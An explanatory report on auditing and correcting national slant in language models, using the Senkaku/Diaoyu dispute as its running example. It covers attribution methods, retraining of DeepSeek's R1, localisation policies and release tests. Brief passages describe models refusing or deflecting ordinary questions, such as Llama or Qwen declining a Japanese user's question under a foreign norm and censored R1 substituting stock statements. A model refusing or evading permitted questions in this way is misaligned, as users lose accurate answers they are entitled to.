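Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much one training example contributed to an answer, without retraining the model. If a model learned from n examples, removing one changes the loss on an answer by about

change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss on that text. H is a matrix describing how the gradients change as the parameters change. A large positive result means that the model would give the answer a lower probability if it hadn't been trained on the example.

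For national framing, the formula works better on the difference between two answers, such as one with "Senkaku" and one with "Diaoyu". Otherwise the highest-ranking examples may just be about islands.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The method also needs the model's weights and training examples, and it is least reliable for large changes to the data. If a slant comes from 50,000 web pages that each contribute a little, no single page will stand out.

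*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct approach, which is to trace a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. This requires access to the full training data, which few companies provide.

Like the search for copied government text, OLMoTrace works poorly when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival tool on a measure of how high each tool ranked the true source. Replacing "Senkaku" with "Diaoyu" throughout a text would cause the same problem.

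A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence after training on many similar ones. The only firm test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes.

Even deleting the relevant demonstrations can mislead the developer when the slant persists. Google DeepMind's team reports in a later note that removing demonstrations of an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. If a model still favours Japan after the developer deletes every demonstration about the islands, the remaining demonstrations could be responsible.

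### A decision procedure for auditors

An auditor with the weights and data for every stage, as with OLMo 3, can work inwards from the finished product:

1. Ask the audit questions through the company's service, then on the downloaded model with and without the company's system prompt. If the slant is present only in the service, look for a filter or a different model version. If it is present only with the system prompt, the instructions are the cause.
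2. Put the same questions to the base model, the model after demonstrations and the model after preference training. Show the base model a few solved examples on unrelated subjects so that it learns the format. Report how much probability each model gives to valid answers, and don't interpret scores based on a small share.
3. Find the stage with the largest change. This is where the slant becomes visible, which may be later than where it began.
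4. If the slant appears after the demonstrations, fine-tune the base model again with neutral versions of the suspicious answers, using at least three random seeds. Then fine-tune a base model from another country on the original demonstrations. A slant that stays with the original base model points to pretraining, and one that moves with the demonstrations points to them.
5. If it appears after preference training, count the pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differ in framing. Repeat the training without those pairs.
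6. Use OLMoTrace or influence functions to find candidate examples within the suspected stage, and confirm them by retraining without them.

An auditor who has the weights but not the data can still complete the first three steps for any checkpoints the company has released. Most companies release only a base model and a chat model, so the auditor can't separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preference training. In that case, the auditor can fine-tune the base model and one from another country on the same neutral demonstrations. If the two still differ in the same direction as the companies' chat models, pretraining is at least part of the cause. If they don't, the company's own post-training is the most likely cause. The auditor can also use a crosscoder to find further subjects to test.

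An auditor with access only to the service can compare the consumer app with the programming interface, try other companies that host the same model, and ask in several languages. These comparisons may reveal a filter or a system prompt but can't identify a training stage. A large gap between languages could come from slanted pretraining text or from demonstrations that differ by language. The auditor should ask the company for its system prompt, the names of its data suppliers and its annotators' guidelines, and record the stage as unknown if the company refuses.

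## Correcting the examples or adapting them to each country

Once an auditor has traced a slant to the training examples, the developer can delete the nationally framed ones, rewrite them, add others to offset them, or leave them alone and correct the finished model. Suppose a dataset pairs the question "Who owns the Senkaku Islands?" with the answer "Japan owns the Senkaku Islands, which are part of Ishigaki City in Okinawa Prefecture." The answer is correct under Japanese law, but it presents Japan's claim as settled.

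| Option | What the example becomes | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing | 0 |
| State the jurisdiction | The question asks which city the islands belong to under Japanese law. "Under Japanese law, they belong to Ishigaki City in Okinawa Prefecture." | 11 |
| Attribute the claims | "Japan administers the islands and regards them as its territory. The People's Republic of China, which calls them Diaoyu Dao, and Taiwan, which calls them the Diaoyutai Islands, also claim them." | 31 |
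| Give several accounts | "Japan's government says that it incorporated the islands in 1895, after surveys had found no sign of Chinese control, and that rival claims began only in 1971. China's says that Chinese seafarers had named them by the early fifteenth century and that Japan seized them during the war of 1894–95. Taiwan's says that Japan annexed them secretly and that the United States administered them for decades after 1945. Japan administers them today." | 72 |
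| Balance the set | Three examples, which ask why Japan, China and Taiwan each claim the islands, under each claimant's own name for them | About 25 each |
| Keep local versions | Tokyo: the original answer. Beijing: "China owns Diaoyu Dao and its affiliated islands." Taipei: "Taiwan owns the Diaoyutai Islands, which are part of Toucheng Township in Yilan County." | 8 to 14 |
| Correct the model afterwards | The example stays, and the company instructs the finished model to state who administers a disputed territory and who claims it. | About 31, if the model complies |

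Deleting the example is quick, and sensible if the dataset doesn't need it. But users will still ask about the islands, and the model will answer from its pretraining and the remaining examples. A developer who deletes every example that annotators disagree about also removes examples on the subjects where the model most needs guidance.

Stating the jurisdiction makes the answer accurate everywhere and shortens it, but it also narrows the question, so the user never learns that there is a dispute. This option works much better for ordinary law. For example, "An employee on probation can resign with three days' notice" is correct for every reader once "in China" is added.

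Attribution adds 17 words and gives the user the information they need most, but it doesn't explain why the governments disagree. Including several accounts does explain this, but makes the answer five times as long as the original. That would suit a student writing an essay but annoy someone labelling a map. The developer also has more facts to check and still has to decide whose account comes first.

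Balancing the set treats the three governments equally overall, but each example remains one-sided. The model might learn to take its position from the name in the question, so that people who write "Senkaku" get Japan's reasons and people who write "Diaoyu" get China's. Users would then get only their own side's reasons, even though the dataset is balanced. Local versions produce that result by design. Their answers are short and familiar, but at least two of the three must be wrong about who owns the islands.

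For this question the attributed answer is the best default. The longer version is worth keeping for users who ask about the history.

### Naming the country or asking for it

When the answer depends on the country and the user hasn't named one, the model can ask. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of multilingual models, recommends this for subjects such as tax, labour, healthcare and immigration, and warns against inferring the country from the language. Someone asking about sick pay in Spanish may well live in Chicago. If the model must answer immediately, it should briefly compare several jurisdictions or begin by stating which country it has assumed.

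Frequent questions slow the conversation down and, according to the audit, may burden newcomers and international students who don't yet know the local terms. A demonstration can avoid some of this by combining the answer with the question: "In Germany the notice period during probation is usually two weeks, and in China it is three days. Which country do you work in?"

A builder can check such demonstrations with a scoring rule from *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information. The rule treats a question as American only if it contains an explicit cue, such as a US state or Medicare. When a question has no such cue, an answer fails if it presents an American regulator as the authority or "$250,000 insured" as a universal norm for bank deposits. It passes if it prominently says the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules.

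The rule covers only American defaults, so an answer that assumed British law without saying so would pass. A builder should apply the same test to every country that the question doesn't name.

### Training on several viewpoints

*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim et al., 2025) tested whether a small set of examples can teach a model to present several viewpoints. Four writers at Google produced 300 answers to questions on controversial subjects, and annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5 for neutrality. The writers deliberately included bad answers, and 128 scored below 3. The team used the scores to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers instead of having it copy a fixed one.

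The trained model gave neutral answers 99.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the strongest alternative, a form of fine-tuning. Quality gains were larger, with the share of answers that included supporting details rising from 60% to 85% and the share that avoided oversimplifying rising from 69% to 91%. The results did not differ statistically on 30 topics absent from the training examples.

This is encouraging for a builder, because 300 examples is a manageable number. However, the team chose its topics from an American perspective, and this shows in one of its published examples. The question is whether "we" should never lower the drinking age. The answer sets out both sides and scores 4 out of 5, but nothing in it identifies the country as the United States. In most countries an 18-year-old can already buy a beer, so the answer balances two American positions but is still written as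 if the reader were American.

Hoffmann and colleagues also chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. This may suit a debate about values, but it is a poor rule for factual demonstrations. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which inspired the project but is stricter, editors should attribute contested claims, state uncontested facts without attribution, and reflect how much support each view has. A builder should follow Wikipedia here, because if every national claim gets equal space regardless of the evidence, a government can get half the space in an answer just by making a claim.

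Another approach leaves the training unchanged and gives the model documents from each side when it answers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reports that having GPT-4o weigh opposing documents raised its agreement scores on territorial disputes by 15% and 19.6% over ordinary retrieval. But these scores measure agreement with the country that controls the territory, not neutrality.

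The documents can also change an answer for no obvious reason. In a case study, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o which country the Spratly Islands, claimed by six governments, belong to. Without documents, it answered Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and China in both Chinese scripts. Adding English documents switched the Chinese-language answers to Vietnam, although most of the documents were neutral. When the researchers supplied documents in the language of the question and requested citations, the English and Malay answers switched from Vietnam to China. Developers who rely on retrieval therefore have to test the answers as well as check that the documents are balanced.

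### What retraining changed in DeepSeek's R1

The best-tested attempt to correct a finished model is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained by the American search company Perplexity. In the model's public description, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" with no loss of reasoning ability. The company tested the model on about 1,000 prompts covering censored subjects. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary of the release, raters found no censored answers, whereas the original model had censored about 85%.

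Microsoft, which retrained R1 separately, confirmed that R1 1776 answers questions the original avoided. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that both retrained models scored 99.3% on 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages. (The page says Microsoft's model "blocked" them, evidently a slip for "unblocked".) But Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics in Chinese, which Perplexity's tests had not revealed. Microsoft was promoting a rival model, so independent replication would be useful.

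A model that answers more questions does not necessarily answer them correctly. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared R1 1776 with the original on 600 sensitive prompts, after getting the original to answer them. One model judge rated the original's answer more factual in 62.5% of cases, and another did so in 58.2%. A judge also rated the original's answer closer to that of OpenAI's o3-mini in 69.8% of cases.

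These figures need some caution because the researchers were arguing for their own method of getting R1 to answer, all the judges came from OpenAI, and similarity to an OpenAI model doesn't measure neutrality. Still, their published example is troubling. R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader and key organiser of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and the judge marked the claims as invented. Training heavily on censored subjects might make a model bring up Tiananmen where it doesn't belong, although one example can't establish that.

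The same study shows why counting refusals is a bad way to judge a correction. Among roughly 10,000 prompts that triggered censorship in the original R1, only 2.7% produced an explicit refusal, while the rest produced a standard, positive statement about China.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) supports this with a study of models that users had modified to stop them refusing. It found that a bias about Taiwan remained and depended on whether the question was in simplified or traditional characters. The paper also cites a public benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, in which Kimi K3 passed all ten opening questions in traditional characters but only one in simplified, so a developer who tested only in traditional characters would have missed the problem.

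Compressing a model can undo part of a correction. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered sensitive questions at full precision, but refusals in line with Chinese censorship returned when its parameters were rounded to 8 bits to save memory.

Japanese companies have a commercial reason to attempt such corrections, since many of them build on Chinese models. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, retrained Kimi K2.6 for Japanese users in 2026. It reports that, on a test it wrote itself, the score for answers that don't lean towards one country's values rose from 34.1% to 56.3%, while general ability held up. The improvement is large, but many answers still fail. Such retraining has uneven results, as Ito and Takaguchi's tests of four Japanese models showed.

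Instructions are cheaper than retraining and easier to reverse, but simple ones had only a limited effect on the models that Salnikov and colleagues tested. They are still a reasonable temporary measure while someone rewrites the examples.

### What developers and national projects promise

OpenAI has the most explicit policy on local versions. It offers governments a version of ChatGPT customised for their citizens, and it is testing one for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI says in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise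 objectivity.

These commitments cover the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not all apply to a chatbot that another company builds on an OpenAI model. The commitments are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, so customers should check the current wording.

The policy also leaves hard cases open. Using "Diaoyu Dao" in a Chinese answer is arguably just a matter of language, since it is the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands, but using it in an English answer would mean taking a side. A national history curriculum is harder still, because choosing what pupils learn means choosing which facts to emphasise. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version suited to the United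 Arab Emirates' dialect, culture and law, which may be the policy's next test.

Anthropic has concentrated on politics within one country. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, represent several perspectives where there is no consensus, and describe each side's views in words that side would accept. The company tries to achieve this through hidden instructions and by rewarding answers that fit a set of written traits. Companies that build on Claude don't have to follow the same standards.

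To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and used a language model to compare how well each tested model served both sides.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge, though GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample, while human raters in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Claude had its usual hidden instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The company was also under some pressure to publish. Fortune (2025) notes that the work appeared as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

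Anthropic mainly tested American political debates and did not test international ones, so a model could score 100% and still always write "Senkaku", Japan's name for islands that China also claims. The method would be easy to extend to such disputes, for example by asking a model for the best case for Japan's claim and the best case for China's, then comparing the two answers.

Some countries want their own models. The Japanese developer Shisa.AI, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, argues for homegrown AI on grounds of culture, privacy, "geopolitical resilience, and ultimately, independence". But its largest model started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and some of its smaller ones from Alibaba's Qwen. TAIDE, Taiwan's government-funded project, also started from Llama and trained it further on text in traditional Chinese characters. These projects give a country control over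 the last stages of training but still depend on foreign pretraining, so a government still needs an audit to find out what its national model has inherited.

### Whether answers should differ between countries

People who want the same answer everywhere point out that Japan's cabinet acted in January 1895 whether the user is in Tokyo or Beijing. If a company tells each user what their government prefers, two students who compare notes will find that at least one of them has been misled. Local versions also invite censorship. Once a company can remove a famine from one country's version, it will find it harder to refuse the next government that wants something removed. Each version also needs its own tests. Ten national versions in twelve languages make 120 combinations, and few companies would test them all properly.

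The opposing view is that a single answer always reflects a particular country. In practice it tends to be in English, use English names, and assume the law of the developer's home country, leaving users elsewhere to translate and adapt it. Countries already make their own legitimate choices about school curricula, consumer law and the limits of speech. Germany, unlike the United States, bans Holocaust denial, and few people would call that ban an attack on facts.

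Developers' motives strengthen this argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI presents its offer to other countries as a way to spread democratic values and help the United States counter China. A government that shares those values may still prefer not to import them from a company in San Francisco.

Ito and Takaguchi identify a difficulty for both sides. They ask where the boundaries lie between China's official values, Western norms and Japanese ones, and how to measure them. When Llama declines a Japanese user's question because of American ideas about safety, it applies a foreign norm, just as Qwen does when it declines.

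A middle position would adapt defaults such as law, units and holidays to each country and leave disputed facts alone. The Senkaku example shows that legal defaults and disputed facts can't always be separated. A model that follows the law of the user's country would tell a user in Japan that the islands belong to Ishigaki City and a user in Taiwan that they belong to Toucheng Township, so a rule about law produces contradictory answers about territory.

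A better rule is to ask whether the local answers could all be true at once. China's national day is 1 October and Taiwan's is 10 October. Both statements are true, so the model can give whichever one the user needs. The Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands can't belong wholly to both Japan and China, so the model should give every user the same answer and attribute each claim to the country that makes it.

| Question | Can the local answers all be true? | What to adapt |
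|---|---|---|
| How much notice must I give my employer? | Yes | The country whose law applies, named in the answer |
| How hot is it in July? | Yes | The place and the units |
| Who owns the Senkaku Islands? | No | The language and the order of the names |
| What is Russia's population? | Not if one figure includes Crimea and the other doesn't | Nothing; state what the figure covers |
| Who invented the radio? | Not if each answer names a single inventor | Nothing; name the main claimants |

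Compatible answers can still be slanted by what they leave out. A British account of photography that mentions only Talbot doesn't contradict a French one that mentions only Daguerre. The developer therefore also needs to work with readers from the countries concerned to list the core facts that every version must include. A local version can add facts, such as more about Daguerre for a French pupil, but it can't omit any on the list.

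With these two conditions, the middle position is fairly defensible. It answers the complaint about exporting one country's defaults in the many everyday cases where that complaint is strongest, without giving governments their own versions of contested events. It doesn't satisfy a government whose law forbids one of the core facts. In that case, a company can withhold the answer and say the law requires it to, or stay out of that market. An altered answer that looks complete is worse than either option, because the user has no reason to look further.

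### A checklist for release

For every corrected example, the developer should keep the old text, the new text, the reason for the change, the country where the answer is correct and the date it was last checked. The public description of the model should name its base model, any models that wrote training answers, the languages and scripts that the developer tested, and anything omitted because of a law. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* quotes a useful precedent from NVIDIA, which states that it tested one of its models for unwanted bias only in English. A customer in Taipei who reads this at least knows to run their own tests.

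The developer then retests the model. The limits below are judgements, and a medical or legal service should set stricter ones.

| Retest | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Questions about law, tax and health that don't name a country | More than 5% of answers assume a country without saying so |
| Each disputed question in every language, script and local version | Any difference in the core facts that a human reader confirms |
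| Matched questions about subjects that embarrass each country | Clearly more refusals, evasions or missing facts for one country than for another |
| Disputes absent from the corrected examples | A new lean towards any country |
| General knowledge and reasoning in every supported language | A statistically significant fall |
| The compressed, hosted version that customers will use | Any failure that the developer's own copy didn't show |

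Existing question sets cover part of this work. *Location Not Found* (2026) provides 2,156 question-and-answer pairs whose answers depend on the country. These pairs come from 44 questions, in 12 languages, with answers for 49 places, so a developer will want to add local questions. For territory, the consistency score in BorderLines, by Li and colleagues, compares the answers to one question across all the languages it is asked in. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) contains 31 facts on subjects that are sensitive in China, each paired with false statements of the kind a censored model would rate as more likely. One question per subject is too few, because one tested model rated the truth about troops at Tiananmen Square in 1989 as much more likely than the false alternative, yet favored a falsehood about censorship of the subject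 today by a similar margin.

A test of refusals also needs a comparison model. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing dataset on Chinese censorship, because many of them were harmful in any country. They found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive texts, so the retest should include direct questions.

A small sample can make the failure rate look lower than it is. If 15 of 300 answers assume a country, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 5%, the developer should accept no more than 8 failures in 300.

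The most sensitive comparison of the old and new models' general ability uses only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the new model is tested on 500 questions and gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 3 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 1.8 percentage points, but if the correction had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The developer should find out what the 12 questions have in common before releasing the model.
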